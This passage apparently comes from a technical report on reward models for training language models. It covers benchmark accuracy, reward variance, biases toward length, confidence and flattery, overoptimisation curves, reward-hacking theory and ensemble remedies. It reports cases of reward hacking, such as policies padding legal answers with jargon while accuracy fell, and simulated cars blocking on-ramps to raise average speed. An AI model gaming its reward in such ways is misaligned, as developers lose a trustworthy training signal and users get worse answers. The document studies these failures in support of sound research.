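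This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Nine is a small sample, and the reward models were all strong enough that small differences in score may have been noise. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the old and new benchmarks are less consistent for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik's team trained.

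Frick and colleagues' proposed replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations, had a correlation of 0.77 with the visitors' ratings. Plain accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, especially when they gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories (up to 0.80). That fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever its reward model scores inaccurately. However, the team compared dozens of measures against only nine outcomes, so a few were likely to fit well by chance. Frick had also helped build the two reward models that ranked highest.

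### Why accuracy isn't enough for training

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the policy's likely responses to a prompt.

Suppose a policy answers a customer's complaint in one of three ways, and two reward models score them:

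| Reply | Probability | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Polite but unhelpful | 40% | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Solves the problem | 10% | 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Reward model A orders all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Reward model B ranks the curt reply above the polite one, so its accuracy is 67%. But the variance is only 0.000044 under A, compared with 0.0825 under B.

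In the simplest form of training, each reply has an adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. One step changes the logit by:

probability × (score − average score)

The average score under A is 0.506, so the logit of the good reply rises by 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.0014. Under B the average is 0.15, so the logit rises by 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, about 60 times as much. After one step, the policy solves the problem 10.02% of the time with A and 11.2% with B. Average true quality, which started at 0.3, rises eight times as much with B, even though B is wrong about the other two replies.

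Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time training needs to increase the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

One remedy is to multiply A's scores by 50. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation, which in this example would remove most of B's advantage. But this also magnifies any noise in the scores, which could easily exceed A's 0.01 gaps. A reward model can also have a wide range of scores overall and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy actually writes, because most of that range separates good answers from gibberish that the policy never writes.

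The researchers tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a stronger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate, but the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true quality of policies trained on learned reward models levelled off sooner than with the true reward, and sometimes fell.

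After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth reward model, and Razin and colleagues warn that other sets of reward models can give a different result. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Variance alone can be misleading. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match.

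A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which models wrote the test responses. The reward model trained only on other models' responses ranked such responses correctly 76.2% of the time, but the policy's own only 58.7% of the time. The one trained only on the policy's responses scored 63.0% on other models' responses and 66.0% on the policy's. A benchmark made of other models' responses would therefore have favoured the reward model that was worse at judging this policy. RewardBench 2 has the same limitation for any policy outside the pool of 20 models that supplied most of its responses.

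An AI judge's advantage over a scalar reward model can also shrink when the judge is used for training. *RRC* (2026) compares a scalar reward model with a generative one, which writes out its judgement, both trained on the same preference data. The generative model was much better at ranking responses, but most of its lead disappeared when it had to score each response for reinforcement learning. Tied scores are a likely reason. When Malik and colleagues asked judges to rate responses from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several responses the same rating, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

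### Rewording, length and flattery

A reward model that measures quality should rank two answers the same way after a rewording that doesn't change the quality of either. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* by applying 28 kinds of change to the original RewardBench, such as paraphrasing answers, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in code. The accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, sometimes to worse than guessing. The scalar reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

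High scores on the math questions can mislead, because some of the accuracy came from recognizing how the answers were formatted. In the original benchmark, every right solution put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

Some changes were less natural, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code and "good" after every line of incorrect code. Programmers rarely do this, but a policy in training might start writing "good" after its code if that raised the score. Unusual inputs therefore matter more for a reward model than for most software.

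Length is the best-known superficial influence on scores. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school math, using a wrong answer, a short right answer of about 170 words and a padded right answer of about 480. An unbiased reward model would rank the short and padded right answers above the wrong one equally often. An older model favoured the padded answers, as earlier research would predict, but several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

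People share some of these biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that length is a dominant element of style in crowdsourced voting, so a reward model can learn this bias by learning to predict votes well. Detecting it requires a test in which style and quality favor different responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes one that uses only comparisons in which the better response has the plainer style.

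Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalise expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a right answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models tended to score the confident one higher. Such a reward model would push the policy away from what the cargo-bike maker needs, because its directors distrust forecasts without a range.

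Wrong suggestions from users also made reward models less accurate. The researchers added such suggestions to questions that a reward model could judge correctly, and the models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The rate was 31% for the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. Its average score of 84.1 on that benchmark does not reflect this weakness, because none of the six domains tests for flattery.

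All five reward models also responded slightly to whether a text resembled the style of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Malik and colleagues had found a similar, small tendency for reward models to favour responses from the model they were built on. This might help explain why lineage matters in training, though neither study tested that directly.

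### New subjects and longer work

A reward model's accuracy in one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Tulu model on two different preference datasets. Training on one dataset gave 93.7% accuracy in focus but 62.9% in factuality, while training on the other gave 71.3% and 74.3%. Combining the datasets raised the average, but a developer still has to know which subjects the policy will be used for.

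Reward models have more trouble judging subtle errors by a single model than comparing answers from different models. When Frick and colleagues paired right and wrong answers from the same model, the best reward model chose correctly 69% of the time across five subjects, and only 59% of the time on graduate-level science questions. Guessing would have given 50%. The reward models were from 2024, and current ones probably know more science, but GRPO needs this kind of comparison between answers from the same model.

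An agent's work is harder still to judge, because the grader must read a record of many actions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of such records. In each pair, two agents had the same request and software tools. Sometimes a tool failed, or the user changed the request halfway through. AI judges chose the better record, and people checked a sample. In the four categories of task, two people's choices agreed with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.71 to 0.86. If each option wins half the time, they agreed on about 86% to 93% of pairs. They agreed more often than InstructGPT's contractors, which isn't surprising because they had written criteria and the researchers had already discarded ambiguous cases.

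The best automated judge, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 70.0% of the time, and the leading reward model from RewardBench 2 did so 65.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On the hardest multi-turn planning tasks, GPT-5 scored 45.8%, which is indistinguishable from chance with only 73 pairs.

Accuracy fell sharply as inputs got longer. Several graders did worse than guessing on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, and judges that read both records together declined most steeply. The longest single record had about 30,000 tokens, so few pairs can have passed 32,000, and the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But the trend is discouraging for work that lasts days, because the average record in the benchmark had at most 6,600 tokens and a month of bookkeeping could easily produce hundreds of times as many.

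*ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests graders on individual steps by tool-using agents, finds that larger and more capable models do better but still need specialised training. That training would probably have to cover the errors that Wang and colleagues observed. Judges gave agents credit for completing the original plan after the user had changed it, rewarded them for repeating a failed command without fixing it, and scored unnecessary tool use above a direct answer. A policy trained on such scores could get a higher reward by running searches it didn't need.

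## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward?

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but training keeps changing the responses, so true quality can rise for a while and then fall. To find when it starts to fall, researchers need to measure true quality throughout training, and human ratings are too expensive for that.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against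 each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers:

| Responses to choose from | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
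| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer from ten responses, but from a hundred it picked a different one, which it scored much higher. Averages over many questions are far smoother than this. In the last row, the gold model scored "a pothole" above "a sponge", which shows a limit of the method. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, but not any further gap between the large one and what people want.

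### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β describes how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it later. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

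For best-of-n, d follows directly from n. Rank all the policy's possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the fraction that a given response beats. Choosing the best of n multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1), since it has to beat the other n − 1. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is 10.0 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. The formula then predicted the result well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

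For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice the peak distance, the gain is back to zero. With made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats or roughly the best of 1,400 responses. By n = 60,000 the gain has fallen only to 1.16, so the decline is slow when measured in samples.

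For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Because α/β is in the exponent, a modest reduction in β moves the peak much farther out. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope, but the alternatives the researchers tried to avoid this extrapolated less well.

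### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, and the improvement came from a smaller β. A larger reward model therefore did little to increase the early gains but allowed training to go further before quality fell.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. New data helped much more than repeating old data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss from 0.693, the level for random guessing, to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

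Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the two peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold once policies can deliberately manipulate a grader.

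The KL penalty is supposed to guard against this problem, but Gao and colleagues found that it raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL without improving the gold score. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. In their experiments, the penalty only stopped the policy from moving as far, which a developer could also achieve by ending training early. DeepSeek took a similar precaution by using reward models only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

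KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning took a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the policy, and also to make it worse. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### The same curve elsewhere

Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and two similar methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. Many of the runs with a loose KL constraint peaked after a quarter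 of the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

Here size did matter, as the smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once and the largest held up much better. This needn't contradict the earlier result, because in DPO one network is in effect both the policy and the reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are more robust.

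The damage was much worse in a more recent case from legal reasoning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model with GRPO and tested it on 320 questions it hadn't seen. Training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones, a loss of 43 percentage points. The answers grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for sounding like a lawyer rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Accuracy on a smaller test set had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. The logged KL at step 45 was below 0.01 nats. The software may have averaged it over tokens, but either way a developer watching for a large KL would have missed the drop in accuracy.

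### Why the curve bends

Part of the shortfall is a selection effect. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus random noise Z that has nothing to do with X. The response with the highest score then probably owes some of it to luck, just as the winning bidder at an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth. If both X and Z follow a normal distribution, Gao and colleagues show that

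expected true reward = average true reward + (proxy score − average proxy score) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise in the reward has the same variance as true quality, a response that scores 3 points above average has an expected true quality 1.5 points above average. If the noise has nine times that variance, the expected true quality is only 0.3 points above average.

But the fraction is always above zero, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true reward. Noise of this kind wastes effort and makes the proxy too optimistic, but it can't explain why the gold score declined. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write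 very long answers where people would prefer a short one.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is enough to reproduce the whole curve. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but appealing to the proxy | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

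On the model's ordinary output the proxy looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

With four draws, the proxy usually helps by choosing the good answer over the mediocre one. With a hundred, the same proxy picks the bad answer 87% of the time, because it mistakenly scores that answer highest and the bad answer is more likely to appear in a larger sample.

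Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out which kinds of reward error do harm. If the errors are unrelated to quality and very large ones are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, relaxing the KL penalty keeps raising true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are much more common than in a normal distribution, the KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose one response in a billion has its score inflated by 1,000 points. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand gains one point of average reward while adding only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence, and the other 99.9% of its responses are no better than before.

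Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. Scores for 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens, but a policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse errors elsewhere.

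If the tails are light, something else must have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality aren't independent. This dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples, the proxy scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for ordinary responses are noisy. The noise averages to zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary responses with large positive errors, because exceptional responses are much rarer. In the limit of strong selection, choosing by score does no better than choosing at random.

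### Small average errors can permit bad policies

Developers usually train and test a reward model on responses from the policy as it was before optimisation. A low average error on these responses can hide rare errors that optimisation makes common. For example, a reward model might score every response correctly at 0.5, except for one worthless response that should score 0 but scores 1. If the policy gives that response once in 10,000 attempts, the mean squared error is 0.0001, and an ordinary test would probably miss the fault. Best-of-16 sampling would select the worthless response on 0.16% of prompts, but best-of-10,000 would select it on 63%.

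Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be even more sensitive. Ideally, it produces a policy that multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β here is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With β at 0.1, the policy in this example gives the worthless response 1.5% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises this to 69% and lowers average true quality from 0.5 to 0.16.

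Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse this exponential weighting in a simplified neural network. They find that lowering β brings the policy closer to the best responses but also magnifies the reward model's mistakes about them, so β works only within a certain range. One remedy is to weight the reward model's own training towards high-reward examples. But a developer who lacks the true rewards has to choose those examples with an imperfect proxy, which narrows the range further.

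Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that holds for any method of choosing among sampled responses. They measure regret, which is how far the chosen response falls short of a better target policy in true reward. Whatever the method, there are cases in which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the original policy's responses. C, the coverage coefficient, measures how much more often the target policy gives its responses than the original policy does. If the target is a single response that the original policy gives once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000. With an error of 0.0001, the regret can then be at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the original policy gives that response once in 100 attempts, the figure is only 0.025. A reward model that is accurate enough to pick out common good work may therefore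 be far too inaccurate to find excellent work that the policy rarely produces.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold, and they observed this on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose with n and then fell. Their bound describes the worst case. A reward model whose mistakes fall on low-scoring responses would do much better than its mean squared error implies.

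There is also a guarantee in the other direction. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the original policy's behaviour. The part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the true reward can then mislead the policy only as far as the policy has moved. This gives a lower bound:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

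Both gains are in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the policy has moved, but it penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. In the three-answer example, the bound guarantees an average true quality of at least 0.82 for best-of-4 and 0.76 for best-of-16, and the actual averages are almost exactly the same. For best-of-100 it guarantees only 0.44, below the starting point of 0.74. So a correlated proxy is useful over a limited distance from the starting policy, and a higher correlation extends that distance.

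A proxy that correlates with the true goal under normal conditions can be misleading once optimisation takes a model far from those conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars in a traffic simulator, using average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic already on the motorway moving fast while everyone else waited. Commute times were about 25 times worse than under the original driving policy.

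### How rarely is a proxy completely safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked for a stronger guarantee. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms counted.

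This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof works by mixing the best policy with the worst in varying proportions. Any other policy is worth the same as some mixture under the true reward, and the same as some mixture under the proxy. If these mixtures differ, then a mixture between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the proxy is hackable.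 If they match for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The negative result still holds among policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, and among nearly deterministic ones. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies, but a language model gives a probability to each response and can adjust these probabilities continuously, so the negative result is the relevant one.

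A hackable proxy could lead training astray, but it won't necessarily do so. The definition of hackability treats a tiny loss on an unlikely path the same as a disaster. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training would rarely come across. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and Laidlaw and colleagues rejected it for that reason. Still, the theorem implies that no proxy, however carefully designed, is safe to optimise without limit unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

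In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider how much information about people's preferences a proxy reward would need if an agent understood its environment perfectly and found the policy with the highest proxy reward. Under their conditions, nearly all possible outcomes are bad, and an agent that acts at random is too incompetent to bring most of them about. A perfect optimiser can reach any of them, so it is safe only if the proxy contains an enormous number of bits about the true reward. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit. No current model resembles this perfect optimiser, but Marklund and colleagues also prove a result closer to practice, that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

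### How much improvement can comparisons buy?

The best point to stop optimising should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model but found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one, derived from a simple model, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

In their model there is a large stock of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. An annotator compares M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The policy then uses the results to choose a response, while staying within K nats of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain over the base policy is at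 most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two parts, one for each quantity in the brackets. The first concerns how far the policy may move. The base policy picks its response without regard to reward, so its rewards follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Raising the mean of that distribution by Δ requires a KL of at least Δ²/(2σ²). With a KL limit of K nats, the policy can therefore gain at most σ√(2K), however good the data are. This explains why the gold score in the earlier experiments initially rose roughly with the square root of KL.

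The second limit comes from the comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average no more than 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average result. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The maximum of that many draws from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The policy is subject to both limits, so the smaller one applies.

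The bound grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons include about 2,000 responses that suit the prompt, and the bound is 3.9σ. With 10 million comparisons, a hundred times as many, it is 4.9σ. Raising it by another standard deviation would take about 2.3 billion comparisons.

The formula also suggests a stopping point, K = log(1 + 2pM), beyond which further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. For 100,000 comparisons this is 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches at around n = 5,400. Past that point, extra computing power spent on search is wasted unless the developer also collects more comparisons, about 2.7 times as many for each further nat.

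Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, and it reaches that factor only when many of those responses suit the prompt. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, only four or five of the 447 responses would suit the prompt, so a real reward model could fall far below the 3.9σ ceiling.

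The bound alone doesn't imply that quality will fall. In this model, the ideal proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward of any policy then equals its average true reward, so optimising harder eventually stops helping but never lowers quality. Quality can fall only if the reward model generalises wrongly from its data, like the one that kept rewarding length.

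### Testing the square-root-of-log law

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series as the gold standard. A small Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena's data, and the gold model compared them in 300,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score its choices reached at any n.

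For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, so the returns from more data clearly diminish fast. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference that could easily be chance, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. The choice hardly matters within the range they tested, but it would in an extrapolation, because each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement under log M and a little less than the one before under √(log M).

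The experiment used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, and a model provided the comparisons. The researchers leave training a policy and using human comparisons to future work.

The least realistic assumption is that the responses' rewards are independent, so comparing two responses provides no information about any others. A real reward model generalises. If it learns from a few hundred pairs that invented citations are bad, it can mark down invented citations in millions of new responses. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for this generalisation. But they tested on new prompts and new responses, so if their theoretical model were literally true, the comparisons should have been useless. The formula fits well even though the theoretical model only loosely describes how the learning happens. Where quality depends on a few features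 that a reward model can learn thoroughly, the limit from data could disappear, leaving only the limit from K.

The result also depends on the assumption that gold scores are normally distributed. For the four test prompts that the researchers examined, the scores were skewed towards low values, so outstanding responses were if anything rarer than a normal distribution implies. In work where a rare idea is worth far more than a competent one, such as devising a business strategy, the best response would improve much faster as the number of responses grew. As another simplification, the model fixes all the pairs in advance, whereas developers often collect new comparisons on the responses of a partly trained policy. Under the formula from Gao and colleagues, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final score. Each doubling of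 the number of rounds would add the same amount, so each further round would add less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

Finally, the limit from data applies only to what a grader can learn from comparisons. A program that checks an answer can score every response the policy might write, including those no annotator has seen, so M sets no limit for such tasks. A grader that looks up a memo's sources would also have information beyond its training comparisons, though it would still depend largely on them for questions of business judgement.

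## What has been tried to make learned reward models more robust?

The easiest protection against overoptimisation is to stop training before quality falls, much as DeepSeek limited its use of reward models for R1. Stopping early limits the damage but leaves the reward model's mistakes in place, so the policy never gets better than its peak. The developer also needs some measure of true quality to know when to stop.

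Correcting the reward raises the peak quality that training can reach. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, an α of 1 and a β of 0.5 allow a gain of at most 1.36, even if the developer stops training at the best moment. A reward model with fewer faults, and so a β of 0.4, raises this limit to 1.79 and lets the policy move 65% farther before quality declines. Some of the repairs below correct the reward in this way, and others mostly make it easier to stop in time.

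### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree about ordinary responses and make different mistakes about strange ones. An ensemble exploits this by scoring each response with several models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest (worst-case scoring), and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With invented scores from five models and a multiple of 0.5, they work like this:

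| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.1 from all five | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Off-topic | 3.0 from one, −0.5 from four | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.78 |
| Padded | 1.0 from all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the decent one because of a single large error, and the two conservative rules don't. None of the three corrects the padded answer's score, because every model overrates it.

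Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and five proxies with 44 million parameters each learned from the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model. When they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, the improvement was about 75%. Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimisation, but averaging the proxies' scores did when the labels were noisy. Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO, where the conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

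Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using labels from people. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. In best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes. A separate AI judge, not trained on those data, found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

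Even when the members of an ensemble were pretrained separately, they shared some errors. Policies trained to be helpful began to write half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when policies were rewarded for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when policies were rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well when a comparison is close, but underestimate it for text far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Coste and colleagues couldn't have detected some errors of this kind because they used a large reward model as the ground truth, so any bias it shared with the small ones counted as quality.

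Errors that reward models share limit how much averaging them can help. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them, averaging five models removes 40% of the variance, and averaging a million removes almost 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for policies trained on an ensemble of n reward models. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches the level it would reach with the models' expected score, at a rate of 1/√n. If that expected score is biased, a bigger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

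Removing even part of an error can be worthwhile because ideal training weights responses exponentially by reward. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 148. If only one of five models makes that mistake, their average score overrates the response by 0.1, which multiplies its weight by 2.7.

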